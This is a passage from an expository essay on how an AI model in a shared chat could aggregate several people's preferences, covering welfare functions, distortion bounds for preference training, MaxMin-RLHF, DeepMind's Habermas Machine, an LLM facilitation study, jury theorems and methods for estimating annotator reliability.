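Rescaling also makes the result depend on which other replies are being considered. If we add a Reply D that Nadia and Tom score 1 and Yusuf scores 5, D becomes the bottom of Nadia's and Tom's scales, which moves their rescaled scores for B closer to their scores for A. The rescaled sum for A stays at 2, but B's rises from 1.75 to 2.25, so B wins even though nobody has changed a score and D comes last.

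The choice of zero causes similar trouble for the product rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, measures each player's payoff from the lowest one that player could get. For the three colleagues, another natural zero is the score that means "no better than getting no reply". If that score is 4, Yusuf gains nothing from B, so B's product falls to zero and C wins. If zero is instead set at the worst imaginable reply, and that reply would score −20, the gains from A become 29, 29 and 21, and A wins. Changing the zero can therefore make any of the three replies win, even though the differences between their scores stay the same.

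When scores are multiplied together, a zero from one person vetoes a reply. *GTAlign* (2025), which multiplies the user's welfare by a measure of the model's own, describes this as an advantage because neither side's interests can be neglected. But if each person's scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, everyone vetoes their least favorite reply, even if they like it a lot.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a different family, which they base on six axioms from social choice theory:

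$$W_a = \frac{1}{a}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{a u_i}\right)$$

At *a* = 0 this becomes the average, and as *a* falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Adding the same constant to everyone's scores never changes the choice, but changing the units now can. For the three colleagues, the choice is A at *a* = 0, B at *a* = −0.1 and C at *a* = −1. If they had scored out of 100, the choice at *a* = −0.1 would be C.

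Personalized reward models don't solve the problem, because they usually learn from comparisons too, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. The gap between two replies' scores reflects how consistently a person chooses one over the other, which may differ from how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will choose a reply without a spelling mistake over one with a mistake, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so Bradley–Terry treats the two flaws as equally bad.

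For a small group, a scale with written labels would probably help more than rescaling the scores. Colleagues roughly agree on what "I would send this as it is" or "I would object to sending this" means, but they may not agree on what an 8 or a 3 means.

### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

Most developers have comparisons between replies but no scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* calculates how much average satisfaction can be lost as a result. In its model, each user's satisfaction with each reply is a number between 0 and 1, but the training method has access only to users' choices. Each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a reply's score is κ times that user's satisfaction with it. A higher κ means people more reliably choose the reply they like better. At κ = 5, someone whose satisfaction is 1 with one reply and 0 with another picks the first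 about 99% of the time, but only 62% of the time if those numbers are 0.1 and 0.

A method's distortion is the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average it achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that users could have been twice as satisfied on average. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

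$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is about 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10.

The proof uses a minority with strong feelings. Suppose a fifth of users value one reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value that reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. At κ = 5, the special reply wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority often chooses it by mistake. Comparisons between the other replies also split evenly. The data therefore look like coin tosses, and no method can identify the special reply, even though it gives an average satisfaction of 0.2 and the others give 0.08.

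| Method | Distortion if training can choose any reply | Distortion if the assistant must stay near its starting version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Nash learning) | Equal to the lower limit | Equal to the lower limit |
| Reward model (RLHF) | At least about κ when κ is large, and at most the square of the lower limit | Can grow exponentially with κ, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

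RLHF does badly in the second column because its data may consist mostly of comparisons with a reply the assistant hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but can rank two replies the assistant does write in the wrong order. Self-play avoids this by testing the assistant against other mixtures of replies it could produce.

People's inconsistency helps reveal how strongly they prefer one reply to another. If someone always chooses their favorite, their choices don't show the strength of the preference, which is why the lower limit grows with κ. If a developer could give the same person the same pair of replies many times, the share of times they chose each one would indicate how much more satisfied they are with one than the other. That works only if the Bradley–Terry model is right about why people waver. The model also gives everyone the same 0-to-1 scale and the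 same κ, so these bounds assume that satisfaction is comparable between people.

They are also worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured actual losses using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The choices were perfectly consistent, so the theory gave no guarantee, but self-play's distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups averaged only 1.28.

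Still, a good average didn't protect every group. For the worst-served group, serving the coffees at random gave a figure of 1.12, which was better than self-play's. Brodkey and colleagues reduced it to 1.08 by serving different mixtures to people in different groups. An assistant could do that in private chats, but not in a shared conversation, where all participants get the same reply.

### Training for the worst-off group

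Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made an early attempt to train an assistant by the minimum rule. They began with a result about what happens when a single reward model has to represent several groups. Let φ be that model's parameters and φᵤ the parameters that would fit group *u* alone. Then

$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \;\geq\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where ηᵤ is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* limits the size of the features the model uses. The mismatch is therefore larger for groups that are small or unusual. A second theorem extends this to the assistant, showing that it must fall short of one trained for that group alone.

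The paper calls this an impossibility result, which slightly overstates what it shows. When groups want different things, any shared assistant, including one trained by the minimum rule, will fall short of a custom-made one. The theorem does show that pooling puts more of the shortfall on small groups.

MaxMin-RLHF has two stages. The first sorts people into groups by their choices. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best fits their feedback, retrains each model on the feedback from the people assigned to it, and repeats. The second stage trains the assistant in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the assistant to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

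Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. The figures below are win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4 for the group that was outnumbered in the skewed data:

| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
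| One reward model, outnumbered 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The last row shows the harm from pooling quite clearly, but the middle row is a fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, whose own training users were evenly split. Against the middle row, the gains are 2 to 8 points on a test of 50 prompts, which could be partly luck. The method also compares the groups' rewards directly, although Bradley–Terry training gives them no common zero, so which group counts as worst off may depend on an arbitrary constant.

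Later work found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly when the worst-off group is also small, because that group's reward model then has little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses one layer of learned features for all groups and fits only a few weights separately for each. On movie reviews with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, where perfect knowledge of its preferences would have given 0.81. On math problems, sharing helped a lot with a 5% minority (0.29 against 0.14), but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%.

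Each person in a group of five is 20% of the membership but may have given only a few reactions, so data is scarcer than that percentage suggests. Features learned from other people's feedback would be essential, but they would work least well for a participant with unusual tastes.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared training a model on the average of the groups' scores, on the minimum, and on a compromise between them. The compromise uses a running record of how well the assistant has served each group, and gives more weight to groups it has served badly. With the paper's settings, a group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. In tests on an international opinion survey with three small models, the compromise gave both the highest average and the highest minimum. Training on the minimum alone produced a lower minimum than the compromise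 did, perhaps because each update ignored the other groups' scores, though it produced a higher average than the compromise in one test on US survey data. All the tasks were multiple-choice, and another model predicted the groups' preferences.

These methods are still being researched. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes some of the work connecting such rules to training as preprint-level and not yet settled practice.

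### When one unhappy person decides everything

Suppose Yusuf's score for Reply A were 4.9 instead of 1. The minimum rule would still choose C, so Nadia and Tom would each give up four points for Yusuf to gain 0.1. Under this rule, a participant who dislikes everything would decide every choice, and anyone who learned the rule could do the same by exaggerating their dislike.

Defenders of the rule can reply that one person's objection is sometimes the only one that matters. If a project summary mentions Yusuf's medical leave, it doesn't matter that the others like how clear it is. But that example only supports giving great weight to serious harm, while the rule gives all the weight to the least satisfied person even when the stakes are small.

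The objection has more force in a chat than in MaxMin-RLHF's experiments, where each group contained dozens of simulated users and one unusual user could not change the group's reward much. In a chat with five participants, each person is a separate group. Prediction errors also matter more. If all five would actually give a reply a score of 5, and a model predicts each score with an independent error of about one point, the lowest prediction will average 3.8. The rule would tend to follow the person whose score the model had underestimated most.

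Softer rules keep most of the protection for the worst-off. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalized Gini function, which sorts the scores and gives the most weight to the lowest, less to the next lowest, and so on. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original scores give 5.0 for A, 5.4 for B and 5.0 for C. If Yusuf's score for A rises to 4.9, A gets 6.95 and wins. An isoelastic rule with α = 5 picks C from the original scores and also switches to A after this change.

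The choice between rules may matter less in practice than in examples designed so that the rules pick different replies. When Bakker and colleagues tried several welfare functions on real groups, they found no reliable difference in people's average or lowest agreement. Their candidates all came from a model meant to write something the whole group could accept, so few of them may have been like A.

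A group could also set a minimum score of 3, discard any reply that someone scores lower, and choose the remaining reply with the highest total. That would remove A and choose B. Yusuf could block a reply he found unacceptable, but his mild preferences would count no more than anyone else's.

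## The Habermas Machine: predicting what a group will endorse

Voting rules and welfare functions require each person's judgement of every candidate reply, which a live chat rarely provides. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that predicts the missing judgements and then applies an aggregation rule to the predictions. It writes statements on political questions rather than chat replies, but it works with groups of about five people, so its experiments are closer to a shared conversation than most research on preference training.

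### The 2022 version

Bakker and colleagues put British adults into groups of four or five and asked each to write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, drafted 16 consensus statements from the opinions. For each person and each draft, a reward model took the question, the person's opinion and the draft as input and scored how likely that person was to agree. A welfare function then picked the winning draft from these scores.

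To train the reward model, the team had participants rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They rated each statement twice so that the team could drop participants who contradicted themselves, about a third of the total. The team then took about 10,400 pairs in which one person had rated the two statements more than a point apart, and trained the model to predict which statement that person preferred.

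The selection step made a clear difference. On about half the questions, members of a group started out on different sides. The table shows how often each version then produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with:

| How the model produced its statements | Divided rounds with unanimous support |
|---|---|
| Trained writer, best of 16 drafts | 40.8% |
| Trained writer, no selection | 31.9% |
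| Untrained writer, shown examples | 31.6% |
| Untrained writer, no examples | 33.8% |

Training the writer did not by itself make unanimity more likely. The gain came from writing many drafts and predicting who would accept each.

The statements also depended on who had contributed. The team sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, although they rated the writing quality about the same. A generic, well-written statement would have pleased included and excluded members equally.

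As mentioned earlier, it made no reliable difference whether the system chose drafts by the average, the product or the minimum. The only comparison that differed from chance went the wrong way, because drafts chosen for their average score pleased the least satisfied member more than drafts chosen for their minimum. The team's explanation is that drafts with a high average tended to have a high minimum too. One of their examples, on whether to ban smoking in the home, has this pattern:

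| Position of the statement | Four participants' ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban in the home | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Ban if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ban in the home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

Different versions of the system wrote these three statements, so they were never candidates in the same selection. If they had been, the first would have ranked highest by the average, the product and the minimum.

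### From private opinions to a group statement

The later system appeared in the journal *Science*, in Tessler, Bakker and colleagues' *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in the developers' summary, proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealized conditions. A session on one question takes about 15 minutes:

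1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A writer model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A personalized reward model reads one participant's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements.
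5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and a second Schulze election, using their real votes, picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques, the opinions and the initial statement to write revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank these too.
7. Everyone chooses between the initial winner and the revised one.

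Participants never talk to each other. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each side separately and then makes a proposal.

The predicted election narrows many drafts to a few, and the group then chooses among them in a real election. A wrong prediction can therefore exclude a good draft, but a bad draft still needs some of the group's votes to win.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' two reasons for replacing the welfare functions with rankings. Welfare functions assume that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, which the developers consider questionable, and these functions may reward people who exaggerate. The Schulze method's independence of clones is useful here, because a model that writes 16 statements from the same five opinions will probably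 write some near-copies.

### Where the disagreement goes

Ordinary preference training gives a reply one score, *r*(*x*, *y*), whoever is judging it. The personalized reward model has one more input. With *q* for the question, *oᵢ* for participant *i*'s written opinion and *s* for a statement, the chance that this participant prefers one statement to another is

$$P_i(s_1 \succ s_2) = \sigma\big(r(q, o_i, s_1) - r(q, o_i, s_2)\big)$$

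This is still the Bradley–Terry model, and the developers still train it on pairs, taken from each participant's own ranking. But each pair now comes with that participant's opinion.

Suppose Ruth writes "keep it short" and prefers Reply X, the short apology, to Reply Z, the full explanation. Ingrid writes "customers deserve to know why" and prefers Z. With pooled feedback, a model can do no better than predict a 50% chance that each person prefers X. If the model also takes their written opinions as input, it can learn to predict 90% for someone who writes what Ruth wrote and 10% for someone who writes what Ingrid wrote.

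The training data therefore needs only individual people's choices, recorded in separate labels without averaging their disagreements. After the reward model makes five separate predictions, the Schulze method combines them into a group verdict. A developer could switch to Borda count or a welfare function without retraining the reward model.

The machine uses the verdict only to choose which statement to show, much as an assistant might choose its next reply, and doesn't train the writer model on it either. The developers trained the writer model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. In the 2022 version, Bakker and colleagues ignored agreement at this stage because they wanted the drafts to take a variety of positions. Quality ratings still pool people's judgements, so if people disagree about what good writing is, the model learns an average of their tastes.

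The predictions are also limited because the model's only information about Ruth is what she wrote. Someone who wrote the same opinion would get the same predicted ranking, even if they would hate a draft that Ruth would love.

Small errors about individuals can become large errors about a close group. Suppose the model predicts each person's choice between two replies correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. The predicted majority then matches the real one this often:

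| Real vote | Chance that the predicted majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 94% |
| 4 to 1 | 85% |
| 3 to 2 | 65% |

Prediction is least reliable when the group is most divided, which is a good reason to keep the real vote in step 5, at least for decisions that matter.

### Against human mediators, and with the critiques removed

Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 people in the UK across all their experiments. One experiment compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, the mediator was a randomly chosen member who received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred to the machine's. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and chose the machine's 56% of the time.

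This is a modest lead over amateur mediators, in an experiment that left out the critique round. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the team controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. For a chat, speed may matter more than the 56%, because the machine wrote its statements in seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

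Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 68%, 64% and 66% of final choices. They might have preferred it only because it came later, after they had put more work into the task. The team tested this with 50 further groups, in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given the critiques. Participants ranked statements higher when the machine had used the critiques, and length didn't explain the difference, so the content of the critiques helped, in addition to any satisfaction people got from writing them.

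Tessler, Evans and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure what it contributes. They report that the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings together with the Schulze method, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed, which agrees with the 2022 figures on unanimity. They also report that the machine's reward model, a version of Chinchilla with only 1.4 billion parameters, did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024 that had no special training for the task. Current models are far more capable, so a developer today would need to repeat that test before paying to collect thousands of rankings.

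People's own views also moved closer together. The team measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average over a session. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't change.

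That comparison separates the effect of mediation from the effect of learning what others think. It doesn't show how the machine compares with an ordinary conversation, since people who only read one another's opinions can't ask a question or offer a compromise. The convergence also wasn't unique to AI, since the team found a similar shift, in an exploratory analysis, in the rounds that human mediators won.

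### How much weight the minority got

A system that looks for wide endorsement could just write what the majority thinks. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to turn each opinion and statement into a list of numbers, which they used to place it on a line between "I agree" and "I disagree" for that question. They then estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the group statement's position on that line.

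People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36. The developers interpret this to mean that the initial statement leans toward the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves toward the minority. Most people preferred the revised version, so the majority seems to have accepted this change.

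The measure is fairly rough, since the position of people's written opinions on that line explained only 41% of the variation in where they placed themselves. It also misses qualities of a statement other than which side it favors, such as whether it gives the minority's reasons accurately. The extra weight in the text didn't lead to extra converts. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

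The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions and discussed the same nine questions. On five of the questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The team checked whether groups had moved toward the side the machine's statements favored and found no significant link. But every group used the machine, so the team had no unmediated groups on the same questions for comparison.

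### Splitting money with a facilitator in the chat

A later study did include such a comparison, in a setting much more like a shared chat. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200. In each of three rounds, each member proposed a split among three charities, chatted with the group for five minutes, and then proposed a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

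The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators, all with the same brief instructions. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some rounds it summarized the discussion, in others it followed principles for spotting problems such as premature agreement, and in the rest the group had no facilitator.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, although the differences were all slightly positive. The groups had little room to improve. On the team's 100-point scale of agreement, the median group had already reached 91 after its first discussion. Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The second experiment's records don't support that impression:

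| | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The facilitator did change where the money went. Groups with the principles-based facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarizing facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33 points each charity would get in an equal three-way split. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis and call it exploratory. Still, the probability of so large a difference by chance was below 0.1%, low enough to remain statistically significant after correcting for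 tests of nine charities and two facilitators.

Transcripts suggest that this happened because the facilitator restated the splits people had proposed, and repeating one person's unusual number made it a reference point for everyone. The facilitator didn't need a view about the charities to have this effect. An assistant summarizing a disagreement about the launch notice could do the same by mentioning Paul's suggestion first or phrasing it better than Paul did.

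The study tested a different system on a different task, so it doesn't refute the Habermas Machine. Its facilitators had only written instructions, with no training on people's preferences, no predictions about individual members and no election. Its groups were dividing a sum of money, had a reason to agree, and mostly agreed without help. The Habermas Machine's participants were often on opposite sides of a political question, and they had time to write out their reasons.

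Most companies, however, offer a lightly instructed model that joins a conversation and posts its own messages. The charity study is the better guide for that kind of product. It shows that measuring a group's agreement, or its members' satisfaction with the assistant, can miss a change in what they decide.

### Is it deliberation?

Several critics object to the Habermas Machine's purpose, regardless of how well it works. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, the philosopher Alessandro Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about moral inclusivity and the nature of the resulting agreement. According to the summary in Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus, and instead treated consensus as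 a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation. On this reading, a machine that searches for the most widely acceptable wording is designed to produce something that good discussion already requires.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, focuses on what the Habermas Machine leaves for people to do. Participants write opinions and rate statements, alone and in private, and the machine does the rest. A language model also drafted most of the questions, which the researchers vetted. Palomo Hernández concludes that the system overemphasizes agreement and gives people a secondary role in their own discussion.

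Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that isolated people exchanging text with a machine aren't deliberating, because deliberation is a social process in which friction helps people understand one another's values. He also notes that the experiments measured agreement but not trust, empathy or respect between participants. He adds that people may examine the machine's statements less critically if they regard it as neutral.

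The developers answer some of this in their later paper, which cites Sætra but not Volpe or Palomo Hernández. Tessler, Evans and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A statement can therefore record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but argue that it frees people from social pressure. In surveys after the sessions, participants usually reported that they had influenced the result, almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often reported learning about other viewpoints. The developers present the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly argue from democratic theory that such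 statements can help a group find its direction but shouldn't bind it.

The surveys partly address Sætra's concern about understanding, but learning that a view exists is different from coming to respect someone who holds it. The training also falls short of the definition of common ground, because the reward model gives no credit for describing accurately where the group is divided. The machine may write a statement that sets out a disagreement, but that statement wins only if the model predicts that people will like it better than one that blurs the disagreement.

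Democratic legitimacy is hardly at stake in a notice about a delayed launch, and the five colleagues can argue with each other in the same channel whenever they like. The criticism that applies best here is that if they stopped arguing, an assistant that always found wording acceptable to everyone could keep Ruth and Ingrid from discovering that they disagree about how much to tell customers. They would then have the same disagreement over every notice without settling it.

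One remedy, suggested in the developers' own paper, is to show people the reward model's predictions so that they can correct them. The assistant might post a draft and say that it expects Ruth to find it long and Ingrid to approve. Either could then correct a wrong guess, and each would know where the other probably stood.

### Chat replies without written opinions

The Habermas Machine always works from participants' opinions. In the channel with the five colleagues, only Paul's one-line correction can serve as an opinion. Ruth's heart and Ingrid's thumbs-down show at most whether they approve of one draft, and Omar and Lena have given no feedback.

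Without information about Omar and Lena, a personalized reward model will predict the same ranking for both, based on the typical person in its training data. Suppose that person prefers the short apology in X. The assistant would count Ruth, Omar and Lena for X and Ingrid and Paul for Z, so X would win 3 to 2. The real vote is 3 to 2 for Z, because Lena wants the full explanation. If the typical person preferred Z, the predicted vote would be 4 to 1 for Z. Either way, two of the five predicted votes would reflect the preferences of people who were never in the channel, which brings back the pooled average that the personalized model was meant to avoid.

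Leaving out the silent members gives 2 to 1 for Z, which is correct here but ignores Omar. A better option is to ask a clarifying question, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest doing when the model is unsure about a person's preferences. Lena could answer "Would you mind if the notice explained the cause?" in a few seconds, and her answer would be more useful than a more elaborate guess.

The assistant could also look for opinions in what people wrote earlier, but that favors colleagues who write a lot and express themselves clearly. The developers warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or a language other than English. Although the election gives everyone one vote, colleagues have less influence on the result if the model often predicts their votes wrongly.

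### Fifteen minutes per reply

People's time is a tighter limit than computing time. With 16 drafts and five participants, the reward model computes only 80 scores, and the *Science* paper reports that the whole system wrote a statement within seconds. But the participants spent about 15 minutes on each question. If an assistant posts 50 replies a week, putting them all through the full procedure would take each colleague more than 12 hours.

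Most replies don't deserve that much attention. An assistant could use the predicted election alone for routine messages, and ask for real votes when a message is important and the prediction is close. A vote is most useful in close cases because, by the calculation above, a predicted 3–2 split is weak evidence of what the group wants.

The critique round suits a chat better than the rest of the procedure does, because people already respond to drafts by saying what is wrong with them. The assistant could post one draft, wait for objections, and write several revisions that take them into account. Tessler and colleagues' results suggest that people would usually prefer the revision. But each of their participants had to write a critique, and did so in private. In a channel, Paul objects in front of everyone, and Lena may decide that he has said enough for both of them. The assistant would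 then underestimate how many people want the change. It could collect objections by private message instead, but that would hide the reasons from the people who most need to hear them.

### Questions with a right answer

Whether to lower the voting age and how to divide money among charities are matters of judgement, but many requests in a work channel depend on facts. If three colleagues believe the product will launch on May 12 and two know the date is May 19, a system that predicts endorsement will tend to favor a notice with the wrong date. It may do something worse and write that the product will launch "in mid-May", which all five could accept but which would give customers less information than any of the five could have given.

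The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and its developers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They see this as true of democratic procedures in general and would address it by adding expert testimony and choosing participants carefully. A work channel has neither safeguard, but it often has a project plan or calendar that contains the relevant facts.

An assistant could therefore separate questions of fact from questions of preference. It would first look up the launch date, discard any draft that contradicts the record, and hold the predicted election among the remaining drafts. The group's preferences would then decide how long the notice is and how much it explains, but not when the product launches. When no record exists, the assistant has to rely on what its colleagues say about the date, and an election in which everyone has one vote gives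 no extra weight to the person who set it.

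## When one participant's feedback should count for more

The colleague who set the launch date is the best person to ask about it, but setting the date doesn't give their feedback more weight on how apologetic the customer notice should sound.

If participants disagree about when the product will launch, their feedback is evidence, and it matters how reliable each of them is. If two want a short notice and three want an explanation, their feedback consists of competing requests, and reliability doesn't settle whose request comes first. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) similarly separates evidence from authority. As an example of evidence, it cites DeepMind researchers who asked annotators whether replies broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

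Paul's "say what actually happened" may mean that he would like a longer notice, that he thinks Reply X gives customers a false impression, or both. The assistant has to find out which before it can weight his feedback sensibly.

### When a majority gets the facts right

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, the theorem concerns a majority vote between two answers. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the voters' errors are independent. If so, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

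Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

So the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation for other groups gives:

| Each person is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
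| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

In the last row, adding voters makes the group less accurate. That can happen in a work channel when a date has changed and most people remember the old one.

*More, better or different?* (2024) reviews versions of the theorem that use the group's average accuracy instead of requiring everyone to be equally accurate. If three people are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, their average is still 70%, but their majority is right 80% of the time. In an extreme case, two people are always right and a third is right 10% of the time. Their average is also 70%, but their majority is always right, whatever the third person answers.

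Independence is harder to get, since colleagues can copy a date from the same old email or copy one another's reactions. In a 2016 working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two assumptions about voters, independence and competence, are in tension. For example, a shared project plan makes everyone who reads it better informed, but it also gives them all the same wrong date when it is outdated.

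The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. A question about a launch date has one, but a question about how long a notice should be probably doesn't. The 3–2 vote for Reply Z shows what most of the group wants, but it isn't evidence that Z is the correct answer.

### How much more an expert should count

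When people differ in accuracy, a simple majority wastes information. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate a 1982 result by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. If errors are independent and person *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, the best rule between two answers gives that person's vote the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. An accuracy of 70% gives 0.85 and an accuracy of 95% gives 2.94. Below 50% the weight is negative, because a person who is usually wrong is useful evidence for the opposite answer.

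Suppose Ingrid runs the launch and is right about its date 95% of the time, while the other four participants are right 70% of the time. She and Paul say May 19. The other three say May 12, so customers would get that date under a simple majority vote. But the weights add up to 3.79 for May 19 and 2.54 for May 12. If the two dates seemed equally likely beforehand, May 19 now has a 78% chance of being right.

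Over all the ways these five might vote, the weighted rule is right 95.4% of the time and the simple majority 90.3%. But Ingrid alone is right 95% of the time, and under the weighted rule only the other four voting together can overrule her. A developer who already knows that one colleague is this reliable gains almost nothing by polling the others, so the assistant could ask only Ingrid.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

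Usually nobody knows these probabilities. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who were studying errors by different observers, published a method for estimating them from the votes themselves. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, count it among the foundations of later work on crowdsourcing. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
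2. Score each person by how often they match the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to people with higher scores.
4. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

The full method also estimates which mistakes each person tends to make, such as calling good replies bad more often than the reverse.

Newer versions estimate reliability while training the language model. *REALM* (2026) learns one reliability number for each annotator, and it ranked simulated annotators correctly in all fifteen tests. On four datasets with several possible answers, its estimates of a true reliability of 0.9 ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. On a dataset with two possible answers, its estimate was only 0.28, because the method has trouble telling skilled annotators from unskilled ones when there are only two options. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback may cause the same problem, since it also offers only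 two options.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses reliability scores to set how much each comparison influences the assistant, giving more weight to those on which reliable annotators agree and less to contested ones. This caution is sensible for questions of fact, but for the launch notice it would give less weight to the comparison between X and Z, which is the one the colleagues care about.

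These methods treat disagreement with the group as error, so they can mistake an unusual taste for poor judgement. Ruth and Omar each agree with the majority on only one of the three possible pairs of notices, preferring X to Y. If a developer scored the five colleagues by their agreement with the majority on those pairs, Ruth and Omar would each get an accuracy of one third and a weight of −0.69. The formula would then count Ruth's vote for a short notice as a reason to send a long one.

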